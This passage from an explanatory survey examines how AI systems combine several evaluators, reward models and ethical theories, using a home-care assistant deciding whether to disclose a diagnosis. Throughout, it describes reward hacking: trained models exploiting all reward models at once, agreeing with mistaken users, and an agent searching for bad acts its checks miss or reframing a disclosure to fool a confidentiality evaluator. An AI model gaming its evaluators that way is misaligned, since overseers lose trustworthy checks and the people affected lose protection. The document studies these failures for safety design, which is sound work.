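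How much redundancy helps depends on how the evaluators' errors are related. Suppose three evaluators each miss 10% of bad acts. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same bad act 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared cause that makes all three fail on the same 5% of bad acts, and their other misses almost never coincide, then all three miss about 5% of bad acts.

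If any check can block an act, adding checks also increases false alarms. With three checks that each independently block 10% of good acts, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of good acts get through, so the system blocks 27.1% of them. A designer could instead have the system block an act only when at least two of the three checks flag it.

| Rule | Bad acts missed, independent errors | Bad acts missed, half of misses shared | Good acts blocked, independent errors |
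|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any of three can block | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% |

If the checks make independent errors, letting any one of them block an act gives strong protection but also blocks many good acts. If the checks share half their misses, this rule catches barely more bad acts than the two-out-of-three rule but blocks almost ten times as many good ones.

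An agent that looks for acts its checks miss will get bad acts through more often than these rates suggest. If it tries 100 different bad acts and each has a 0.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. With a 5% chance each, it is over 99%.

When one language model plays every evaluator, the evaluators' errors could plausibly have a shared cause. The utilitarian and Kantian evaluators may reason differently about disclosure, but if the model misreads the patient's "I suppose she'll have to know one day" as consent, both will approve telling the daughter today.

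Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs, which suggests that better evaluators won't automatically be more independent.

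Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

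In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so sending every disagreement to a person would have caught nearly all the errors, though that person might have had many questions to review.

None of these tasks tests moral judgement. In Kohli's test, an answer is right if it agrees with the majority of 100 people, and a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority readings. Evaluators built on different ethical theories might also share fewer errors than general-purpose judges, but this would have to be measured, because giving evaluators different labels does not make their errors independent.

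### Groups of reward models

The most direct tests of redundancy combine several reward models, then use the combined score to train a language model or select its outputs. In the main early study, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained five copies of a language model from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but when picking the best of 16 summaries, two reward models from different original copies disagreed more than half the time.

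Combining reward models is useful because they disagree. In one test, a reward model picked the best of a batch of summaries, and a larger reward model compared that summary with an ordinary one. A single model's picks won 85.3% of the time on average. Picking by the average score of five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and using five fine-tuned from different pretrained models raised it to 90%. The larger model had learned from the same data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors, but a separately trained judge also preferred the groups' picks to those of single models.

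Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models trained against groups of reward models still learned to exploit them, using several tricks that every reward model in the group rewarded. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant, but about half of the assistant's answers after training. Models trained to write good summaries wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. They suggest that training pushes a model towards answers unlike any in the data, on which all the reward models can be wrong in the same direction.

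This also shows how exploiting one signal changes behaviour that nobody meant to change. The accuracy score was not meant to encourage vagueness, but a model can avoid errors by leaving figures out of its summaries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists similar effects in current training methods. Models learn to agree with users who are mistaken, to pad their answers, and to produce correctly formatted solutions or impressive chains of reasoning that end in a wrong answer. Agreeing with mistaken users is the most serious of these for a moral adviser, which would then fail the test of holding a verdict under pressure. These examples all concern the kind of task that the reward scored, so they don't show that a model that learns to pad summaries will also start breaking confidences.

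Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources such groups need or used their disagreement. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that share most of one network, average the parameters of several reward models, or send each question to specialised parts of a larger one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses the uncertainty of the reward estimate in training, so that the language model gains less from answers with uncertain scores. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, presents pooling different models' judgements as a way to average out individual noise.

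Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why noise averages out and shared error does not. They split each judge's error into a part common to all the judges and a part of its own. With J judges,

variance of the average score's error = variance of the shared part + (variance of the own part) / J

If the shared part of the error and each judge's own part both have a variance of 0.5, the total is 1 for one judge and 0.6 for the average of five, and adding more judges never brings it below 0.5. Disagreement between judges reflects only their own parts. A trick that fools all of them equally causes no disagreement, so a method that penalises disagreement will not penalise the trick. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal the shared part, because a good answer and one that all the judges overrate can produce identical scores.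 Detecting it takes outside evidence of quality, and for moral questions it is hard to say what would count as such evidence.

Their experiment used school maths problems, for which such evidence exists. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and up to five judges chose among them. With five judges, the chosen answer was correct 2.8 percentage points more often than with one, and the judges overstated its quality by less. The judges were small and most of the answers were wrong, so the gain may be a different size in stronger systems.

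### Protecting the worst-served value

Both the average and a weighted sum allow a very high score on one value to make up for a very low one on another, which gives an agent a reason to inflate whichever score is easiest to inflate. Taking the minimum removes that reason but ignores every value except the lowest. Soft maximin is a compromise that counts all the values and gives the most weight to the one doing worst. One form of it, for k scores u₁ to uₖ, is

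V = −(1/λ) × ln[(e^−λu₁ + … + e^−λuₖ) / k]

A λ close to 0 gives the average, and a very large λ gives the minimum. The table uses the earlier scores for telling the daughter and asking the patient, and adds the option of waiting until the daughter has gone home to ask the patient.

| Option (welfare, confidentiality) | Average | Soft maximin, λ = 0.1 | Soft maximin, λ = 1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
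| Tell the daughter (10, 0) | 5.0 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ask now (4, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask later (3.9, 10) | 6.95 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

The minimum ranks asking now above asking later, although asking now gains only 0.1 points of welfare and loses 6 of confidentiality. Soft maximin ranks asking later higher and still ranks telling the daughter last. It also resists crude exploitation. If the assistant found a trick that raised the welfare score for telling from 10 to 100, the average would rise to 50, but the soft maximin score, with λ at 1, would stay at 0.7.

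The experiments with reward models tested the strict version of this rule, with unimpressive results. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score generally worked worse than the alternatives, though it worked slightly better than averaging with some smaller models. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, using the minimum gave a correct answer for 10.8% of problems and using the average did so for 10.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But in both studies the judges were estimating the same quality, so a low score usually meant that one judge had made a mistake. When each score stands for a different value, a low score may mean that the agent is neglecting that value, and these experiments do not test whether the rule prevents this.

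The scores also need a common scale. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another, so adding the same amount to all its scores does not change its predictions. The lowest score may then come from a model that happens to score everything low. They addressed this by training each model to keep its scores centred on zero, but centring welfare and confidentiality scores does not make a point of one worth a point of the other.

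Soft maximin also changes which evaluator an agent has most reason to fool. With λ at 1, almost any gain from telling the daughter has to come from raising the confidentiality score. If the assistant finds a way to tell her that the confidentiality evaluator doesn't count as a disclosure, such as recommending a support group for relatives of people with the disease, that score could rise from 0 to 10 and telling would become the best option.

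## How can ethical theories that disagree be combined?

Ethical theories are harder to combine than values such as welfare and confidentiality, because each theory is a rival account of what makes an act right. One person can care about both values, and a designer can at least ask her how much of one she would give up for the other. Not knowing which ethical theory is correct is called moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) distinguish it from uncertainty about the facts and argue that it should be normal, because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In research they cite, people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

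An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson illustrates the case for hedging. A doctor can't tell which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. One drug cures the first disease but kills anyone with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost completely cures both. The third drug is certainly not the best treatment, but a sensible doctor prescribes it. Asking the patient before telling her daughter might be a similar choice, slightly worse than the best option according to each theory but far better than the worst.

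### The likeliest theory or the best average

Suppose the home-care assistant's designer has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in a theory that only welfare matters and 0.4 in a theory that puts the duty of confidence first. Under each theory, each option has a choiceworthiness score, which measures the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

| Option | Welfare theory (0.6) | Duty theory (0.4) | Expected score | Expected score, duty scale × 10 |
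|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Ask the patient | 8 | 8 | 8 | 36.8 |

The simplest rule is to follow the most likely theory, so the assistant tells the daughter. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the rule's result depends on how one counts theories. If the designer splits the welfare theory into one version about happiness and another about satisfied preferences, and gives each a credence of 0.3, the duty theory becomes the most likely. The assistant now stays silent, even though both versions of the welfare theory still favour telling her.

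Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids that problem, because it adds up the credence behind each option. In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman is choosing dinner. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie, her tastiest option. She has 0.3 in a view that counts pigs but not clams, 0.1 in one that counts all animals, and 0.2 in one that forbids pork. If she followed her likeliest theory, she would choose the pie, but the linguine with clams is most likely to be permissible, at 0.5. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. If clams matter, choosing the linguine may be seriously wrong, whereas she would lose only a little pleasure by choosing lentil curry.

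Maximising expected choiceworthiness does take the stakes into account. It multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds the results, which gives 8 for asking, 6 for telling and 4 for silence. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule for theories that measure choiceworthiness in comparable units. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that the rule needs no new training method, since the credence-weighted sum can serve as an ordinary reward. An agent that combines theories this way therefore maximises a single objective.

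It is hard to put the theories' scores in comparable units. The duty theory doesn't specify whether keeping a confidence is worth 10 or 100 on the welfare theory's scale. Multiplying all the duty theory's scores by ten leaves its ranking of the options unchanged but gives silence the highest combined score, at 40, compared with 36.8 for asking and 6 for telling.

The rule is also vulnerable to fanaticism, where a very unlikely theory determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes. Suppose the designer gives 0.01 credence to a theory that treats a family's right to know as sacred, scoring telling at 0 and the other options at −1,000. After the designer slightly reduces the other credences to make room for it, asking has an expected score of about −2 and telling about 6, so the assistant tells the daughter.

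One response is to equalise the variances by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, before weighting them by credence. Both theories in the table have a standard deviation of about 4.3, so asking scores highest at about 1.9, against 1.4 for telling and 0.9 for silence. Multiplying the duty scores by ten does not change these results, because it also multiplies their standard deviation by ten. The method also prevents the sacred right from dominating. But if a breach of confidence really is ten times as serious as the original scores implied, silence is the right answer and the method wrongly selects asking.

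MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend different rules depending on what information the theories provide. Some theories only rank options, with no measure of how much better one is than another. For these, Ecoffet and Lehman note, MacAskill has proposed the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. In the home-care case, weighting each theory's points by its credence gives telling 1.2 points, asking 1.0 and silence 0.8. Telling wins because the rankings don't record that asking is almost as good as the best option under both theories.

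### A parliament of theories

In a blog post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested treating the problem as a negotiation in a parliament of moral theories, a metaphor he called "a bit under-determined". In Newberry and Ord's more developed version, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain over the options and then vote.

They suggest the delegates should negotiate as though a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In the home-care case, there are 60 welfare delegates and 40 duty delegates. If everyone votes for their favourite, the chances are 60% for telling and 40% for silence. That lottery is worth 6 to the welfare delegates and 4 to the duty delegates. Asking is worth 8 to both groups, so they agree to vote for it. Under ordinary majority rule, the 60 welfare delegates would have no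 reason to negotiate.

In the actual decision, the option with the most votes wins, so a tiny minority cannot win by luck. Because the delegates are imaginary, the designer can stipulate that they don't know about this rule. The scale of the duty scores no longer matters, since the duty delegates compare asking only with their own prospects in the lottery.

The parliament can choose an option that doesn't have the highest expected score. Suppose asking scores 6.5 on the welfare theory and 5 on the duty theory. Its expected score is 5.9, just below the 6 for telling. But both groups of delegates prefer asking to the lottery, so the parliament chooses it.

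Newberry and Ord count such compromises as an advantage, but their preferred voting method can't produce all of them. In the earlier example, asking scored 4 on both values and lost to a coin toss. A lottery between two equal groups of delegates amounts to that coin toss, so both groups would reject asking unless they had some reason to avoid the lottery, such as an aversion to gambling.

Parliaments also inherit the problems of voting. Suppose three theories, each with a third of the delegates, rank the options as follows.

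| Theory | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tell | Ask | Silence |
| B | Ask | Silence | Tell |
| C | Silence | Tell | Ask |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer telling to asking, two thirds prefer asking to staying silent, and two thirds prefer staying silent to telling. An assistant that compares the options two at a time could choose any of the three, depending on the order of the comparisons.

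Considering many decisions together gives delegates more to trade. The welfare delegates might give way on the diagnosis in exchange for stricter reminders about pills. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that voting on each decision separately can lead to a series of decisions that is worse than some other series according to every theory. Putting every decision of a lifetime into one negotiation would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result.

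Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply bargaining theory to the problem. One standard solution, John Nash's, measures each party's gain from an option against what it would get if the parties failed to agree, and picks the option with the largest product of gains. If failing to agree means the 60–40 lottery, asking gains 2 for welfare and 4 for duty, a product of 8, while telling and silence each leave one side worse off. Multiplying the duty scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same.

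Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, returns to the automated moral parliament that he and Mazeika had suggested and describes how its delegates might bargain. In his example, 40% of the delegates are utilitarian, 30% Kantian and 30% virtue ethicists. The utilitarians might want to replace humanity with digital minds that use resources more efficiently, which the Kantians would oppose. The two groups could agree to keep humans alive and maximise human well-being. The AI would have to simulate the delegates and their negotiation faithfully, a task that later designers have given to language models.

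### Voting agents in trolley worlds

Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. They assumed that the ethical theories had no common scale and developed two voting methods to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence.

In Nash voting, a separate network represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes for the episode. At every step, each network can vote for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The networks learn by competing with one another. In variance voting, by contrast, the votes have to reflect the theories' actual scores:

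total vote for an action = sum over theories of credence × (Q − average Q) / σ

Q is the theory's expected total choiceworthiness from taking that action, given how the agent will behave afterwards. The average is over the available actions, and σ measures how widely the theory's values typically vary across situations.

The table gives the utilitarian score first, then the duty-based score. X is the number of people the trolley will hit if the agent does nothing.

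| World | Options and scores | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic trolley | Switch (−1, −1); do nothing (−X, 0) | Follows the theory with more credence, whatever X is | Switches more readily as X rises |
| Double trolley | Push a man (−1, −4); switch (−2, −1); do nothing (−X, 0) | Pushes or does nothing | Often switches if credences are similar |
| Doomsday | Switch (−1, −1); do nothing (−X, 0); cause a disaster (−300, −10) | Behaves as if the disaster were not an option | Does nothing in many cases where it would otherwise switch |

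Nash voting fails in the first two worlds because the networks vote tactically. In the home-care case, the welfare network would spend its whole budget on telling, since it gains nothing by saving votes. Its larger credence would let it outvote the duty network whatever that network did, so asking could not win. When one budget had to last for two trolley problems, the networks saved some votes for the higher-stakes problem. When they trained against opponents whose preferences varied, they occasionally reached a compromise. But training was often unstable.

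Variance voting divides each theory's scores by their spread. It fails in the doomsday world because a terrible option that neither theory would choose widens the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the duty-based scores, which weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else.

The same thing can happen in the home-care case. Suppose the assistant gains the ability to publish the diagnosis online, which scores −10 on the welfare theory and −100 on the duty theory. Both theories rank it last. Adding this option changes the standard deviation to about 7.9 for the welfare scores and 46 for the duty scores, so telling now totals 0.76, asking 0.68 and silence 0.09. As a result, the assistant tells the daughter instead of asking, as it did before the option was added.

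Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman note that the problem returns if even one unlikely theory favours the bad option. They connect it to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that any deterministic voting rule other than a dictatorship must sometimes either choose an option that everyone likes less than another or let an added option change the choice among the others. They show that variance voting avoids the first fault, and they suspect, but haven't proved, that Nash voting avoids only the second.

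Choosing a theory at random, in proportion to its credence, avoids Arrow's theorem but is dangerous for an agent that acts many times. If the agent chooses again at each step, a theory that has a credence of 0.001 and would lead to disaster has a 63% chance of being chosen at least once in 1,000 steps.

Another difficulty arises when a plan takes several actions. In one world, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. Q-learning, a common learning method, calculates the utilitarian values as if utilitarianism will also control the next step. The agent therefore often lied to the guard and then failed to push, which saved nobody and was worse under the duty-based theory than doing nothing. An assistant could likewise wake the patient to discuss her diagnosis and then say nothing about it. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by updating each theory's values using the action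 the whole system actually takes next.

Variance voting amounts to a single objective when σ is held constant. Each theory's weight is then its credence divided by σ, and learning the theories' values separately is equivalent to learning one value from the weighted sum of their rewards. Harsanyi's theorem leads one to expect this form. Ecoffet and Lehman still kept the values separate, and they trained agents across many credences so that a designer could change the balance later without retraining.

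Their experiments illustrate these failures well but give little evidence of how often they would occur elsewhere. They ran each variant once, and where training was unstable they chose the plot they judged most representative of the equilibrium. They also set the theories' scores themselves, so the experiments didn't test whether an agent can recognise what each theory implies in an unfamiliar situation.

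### Majorities with inconsistent reasons

Combining verdicts is easier than combining reasons. Suppose three evaluators agree that the assistant may tell the daughter only if the patient can no longer decide for herself and would have wanted her daughter to know.

| Evaluator | Can no longer decide? | Would have wanted it? | May the assistant tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
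| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Adding evaluators doesn't help, because a panel of 300 split in the same proportions would have the same problem.

A designer can have the panel vote on the premises and derive the verdict from the results. The assistant then tells the daughter, even though two of the three evaluators conclude that it shouldn't. If the panel votes only on the verdict, the assistant stays silent but has no majority reason to give, because most evaluators find that the mother can no longer decide, and most find that she would have wanted her daughter to know.

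Voting on the premises seems better for a system that has to explain its judgements, and an inspector can check each premise separately. But it makes the choice of premises important. Evaluators who disagree about which facts matter, as utilitarians and Kantians usually do, may have no common list of premises to vote on.

### Can a vote replace the moral question?

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of combination that are easy to confuse. Value aggregation combines morally relevant considerations, such as privacy and welfare, into an evaluation of an option. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible facts and moral views. Choice aggregation, which social choice theory studies, turns several people's rankings into a collective choice.

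They also divide a moral decision into three stages. At the evaluation stage, the system identifies what matters about each option and scores it. At the assessment stage, it classifies the options as permissible or not, and at the decision stage it picks one and carries it out. The stage at which the panel votes matters because, in the discursive dilemma, the panel reaches different verdicts depending on whether it votes on the reasons or on which options those reasons permit.

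One example is a system deciding whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a historic war image of a naked child. Censoring it has one point in its favour, protecting children, and one against, suppressing history. Leaving it up has two points in its favour and one against. If an option needs two favourable points, only leaving the photograph up is permissible. If any unfavourable point counts as a veto, neither option is permissible. The evaluations are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of threshold determines which options are permissible.

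Some of Baum and Slavkovik's definitions contain moral choices too. They define uncertainty aggregation as an expected value, which has the scale problem described above, although they allow that there may be other approaches. They also require that adding a positive consideration always raises an option's value. This excludes judging an option by its lowest score, since adding a high score leaves the minimum unchanged.

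Their main argument concerns developers who respond to moral disagreement by asking the public. They claim that such a developer only relocates the moral choices, often to somewhere less visible, because someone still has to decide whose views count, how to record them and how to combine them. The home-care case is a good test of this. Suppose 100 people rank the options like this:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
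|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Tell | Ask | Silence |
| 35 | Silence | Ask | Tell |
| 20 | Ask | Silence | Tell |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the assistant tells the daughter. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes transfer to its supporters' next choices, silence beats telling by 55 to 45. If the winner is the option that would beat each of the others head to head, the assistant asks the patient. Choosing a voting method is therefore a moral choice here, because the same opinions lead to a different verdict under each method.

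Social choice theorists can accept this and still recommend voting. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue in a position paper that social choice should guide AI alignment when people's feedback conflicts. Baum and Slavkovik report that Conitzer and colleagues emphasise properties a good method should have, such as not rewarding dishonest votes and not changing its result when someone adds a near-copy of an option. Counting first choices lacks the second property. If the survey divides telling into "tell her in person" and "tell her by phone", and the 45 votes split roughly evenly, silence wins with 35.

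RLHF already combines conflicting opinions when it fits one reward model to many people's comparisons, usually without anyone choosing the voting method. Developers could at least use social choice theory to identify which method they are using. If 90 of the 100 people ranked asking first, all three voting methods would select it. People who disagree about the diagnosis might also agree on a fair procedure before they know whom it favours. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social choice, but they want developers to justify its assumptions openly and keep them open to revision, which seems compatible with what Conitzer and colleagues recommend.

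The harder disagreement is over who should decide. Conitzer and colleagues emphasise anonymity, the requirement that the result should not depend on who cast which vote. Baum and Slavkovik question this requirement for moral decisions and cite the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some matters are for particular individuals to decide. Sen proved that no method can always satisfy his condition together with other attractive requirements, but it is still a strong consideration in the home-care case. The diagnosis is the patient's, and a survey of 100 people gives her at most one vote in a hundred on who learns of it. Finding out whether the public favours asking her does not respect her authority in the way that asking her does.

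### Identifying theories is not combining them

*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system for an earlier step, working out which theories are relevant to a case. It represents each case by three numbers that add up to 1, one each for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. These numbers place the case in a triangle, called a simplex, with one theory at each corner. A case near a corner fits that theory well, while a case near the middle fits all three.

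They built a set of 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 narrower theories such as act utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care. Most came from people's accounts of their own dilemmas in online forums, and the language model DeepSeek generated more where there were too few. DeepSeek V3 also supplied the three theory scores. A group of classifiers then predicted each case's theory from these scores, the text and details such as intentions and the severity of consequences.

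The system's answer matched the label for the theory 88.89% of the time, compared with about 6.7% for random guessing. This figure doesn't measure how often it reached an acceptable moral verdict. A system could correctly label the home-care case as a conflict involving rights-based deontology and still be unable to determine whether to tell the daughter.

Without the theory scores and related measures, accuracy fell to 85.56%, and with the text alone it fell to 77.78%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 90 cases. If so, the theory scores added only three correct answers. The labels also come partly from the language model that helped write and score the cases, though Aijaz and colleagues report that its scores agreed more closely with human annotators than those of the other models they checked.

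A score of 0.7 for consequentialism means that the case fits consequentialist reasoning well, but it could easily be mistaken for a 70% credence that consequentialism is correct. A newspaper's account of a politician weighing up casualties might score highly for consequentialism even if every reader thought he should have refused to do so. Using the three scores as weights in a moral parliament would therefore give the most delegates to the theory that best matched the description of the case.

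Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't resolve conflicts between theories but selects the closest match. They suggest using its uncertainty to refer ambiguous cases to people. The system was more than 70% confident in its top answer for only about 15% of cases, so a 70% threshold would refer most cases to people.

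## How are several values trained into one language model?

Most language models have no separate part for each value or ethical theory. Developers train one network on many values at once, and a single score usually determines how the network changes at each training step. This works well when the same answers score well on every value. Otherwise, training often improves the model on whichever value is easiest to improve and makes it worse on another. Several methods published in 2026 reduce this problem in fairly small models, but their tests of "harmlessness" measure little of what moral judgement involves.

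### Who sets the weights

Multi-objective RLHF usually trains a language model on a weighted sum of scores from several reward models. Suppose the home-care assistant is trained this way and the daughter asks it what is wrong with her mother. A reply that tells her everything might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for confidentiality, while an offer to ask her mother first might score 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights the totals are 0.6 and 0.5, so training favours telling her. It favours asking first only if confidentiality has more than 0.6 of the weight.

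Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that training on a mixture of helpfulness and safety comparisons amounts to optimizing a weighted sum of the two objectives, with weights set by how often each kind of comparison appears. If a developer has 80,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 20,000 about safety and samples every comparison with equal probability, helpfulness gets four times the weight of safety, even if the developer never decided that it matters four times as much.

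Written principles don't remove this problem. In Constitutional AI, the model first learns from answers it has revised to follow the principles, but the later reinforcement-learning stage still relies on a single score from a reward model. If the model giving feedback at that stage sometimes favours helpful lies, the reward model can learn to score some of them highly, even if the principles rank honesty above helpfulness. People can read and criticise published principles, but they have to test the trained model to find out what trade-off it learned.

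Weights can also vary with the question. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, train a second network to read each prompt and choose the weights, so a medical question could give confidentiality more weight than a question about shopping. The language model receives these weights as an extra input and learns from the best-scoring of its own answers. The weight network learns partly from how easily the language model can produce those answers and partly from reference weights, which come from the reward models' scores:

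reference weight for objective k = e^(rₖ/τ) / (e^(r₁/τ) + … + e^(rₖ/τ))

Here rₖ is the answer's score on objective k, and a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the highest score. With τ at 1, a reply that scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for confidentiality produces reference weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The network therefore learns to give the most weight to the objective on which the answer already scores highest. A reply that disclosed a patient's private information would lower the weight on confidentiality. Training only on high-scoring answers may limit this, but the weights still come from the scores and not from anyone's view of which value should prevail.

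### How a rising total can hide a falling value

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study training in which some objectives improve while others get worse. They derive a rule that predicts the effect of one small training step:

change in a value's average score ≈ η × Cov(r, s)

Here η is the size of the step, r is an answer's score on that value, and s is its combined score. Cov is the covariance of r and s across the answers the model currently gives to a prompt, averaged over prompts. It is positive if answers with a higher combined score tend to score higher on that value, and negative if they tend to score lower.

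Suppose the assistant gives its two replies equally often, and the two values have equal weights. Telling the daughter has the higher total but the lower confidentiality score, so the covariance for confidentiality is negative (−0.01). With η at 1, ten steps raise the chance of telling her from 50% to 73%. Average helpfulness rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and average confidentiality falls from 0.40 to 0.31. The average total rises from 0.55 to 0.57, so a developer who watches only the total sees steady improvement.

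A better reply might keep the diagnosis private, promise to speak to her mother, and offer help with the shopping and pills in the meantime. But if the model hardly ever writes such a reply, training has little to reinforce. Lu and Jiang's analysis of longer training also suggests that training can stall at a solution favouring the easy objectives when the model gives the best answer a low probability. This may be why the same procedure works on one model and fails on another.

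The main experiments trained three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters to solve maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They compared nine existing ways of combining these objectives and one new one. A run counted as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than random noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and the objective that fell was always accuracy. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3, only the plain weighted sum caused interference.

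Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when trained on the weighted sum of all three objectives. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from training on the objectives together.

None of these objectives is a moral value, but one failure could also occur with moral values. When the researchers trained a model to write summaries, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while their faithfulness to it rose. A four-token summary contains very little that could be false. An assistant rewarded for honesty and brevity could learn to avoid lying by saying almost nothing.

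The covariance rule predicted some of the failures. On an instruction-following task, helpfulness ended slightly below where it started, and its covariance with the total was negative for about 42% of prompts. But accuracy on the maths problems fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative. The rule describes only the next small step, so it can miss a decline that develops over many steps.

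Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance drops below a target. At the highest target they tested, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, and conciseness had dropped from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER did not prevent the collapse of the summaries. It also needs a target for each objective, so a designer using it for moral values would still have to decide how firmly to protect each one.

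### One reward model for help and harm

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness can start in the reward model, before it is used to train a language model. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models from GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models. They drew their data from a widely used collection of human comparisons with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. From each starting model, they trained one reward model for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for both.

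In one of their examples, which resembles the diagnosis case, someone makes a request involving an email. The harmless model prefers a refusal because it treats the request as a breach of privacy. The helpful model prefers the informative answer, and so does the mixed model, though less strongly.

One way to measure what joint training loses is to take every test item that at least one of the two specialised models got right and calculate what percentage the mixed model also got right. The average was 57% on tests of helpfulness and 62% on tests of harmlessness, which is low given that guessing between two answers would score about 50%. But the underlying accuracies suggest a more complicated explanation than general interference.

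| Test of helpfulness | Helpful model | Harmless model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, easy) | 87% | 18% | 88% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, easy) | 79% | 36% | 72% |
| Misleading answers (LLMBar, instruction version) | 23% | 65% | 22% |
| Misleading answers (LLMBar, neighbour version) | 23% | 74% | 21% |

The mixed model was within three percentage points of the helpful model on 13 of the 17 helpfulness tests, so adding harmlessness data usually lowered its scores little, if at all. But it did not gain the harmless model's success on tests where a polished answer is the wrong one. Tanwar and Atanasova take that success as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deception. However, the harmless model chose the better answer to ordinary instructions only 18% of the time. It may simply have picked whichever answer looked less helpful,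 which is an advantage only when the more helpful-looking answer is wrong.

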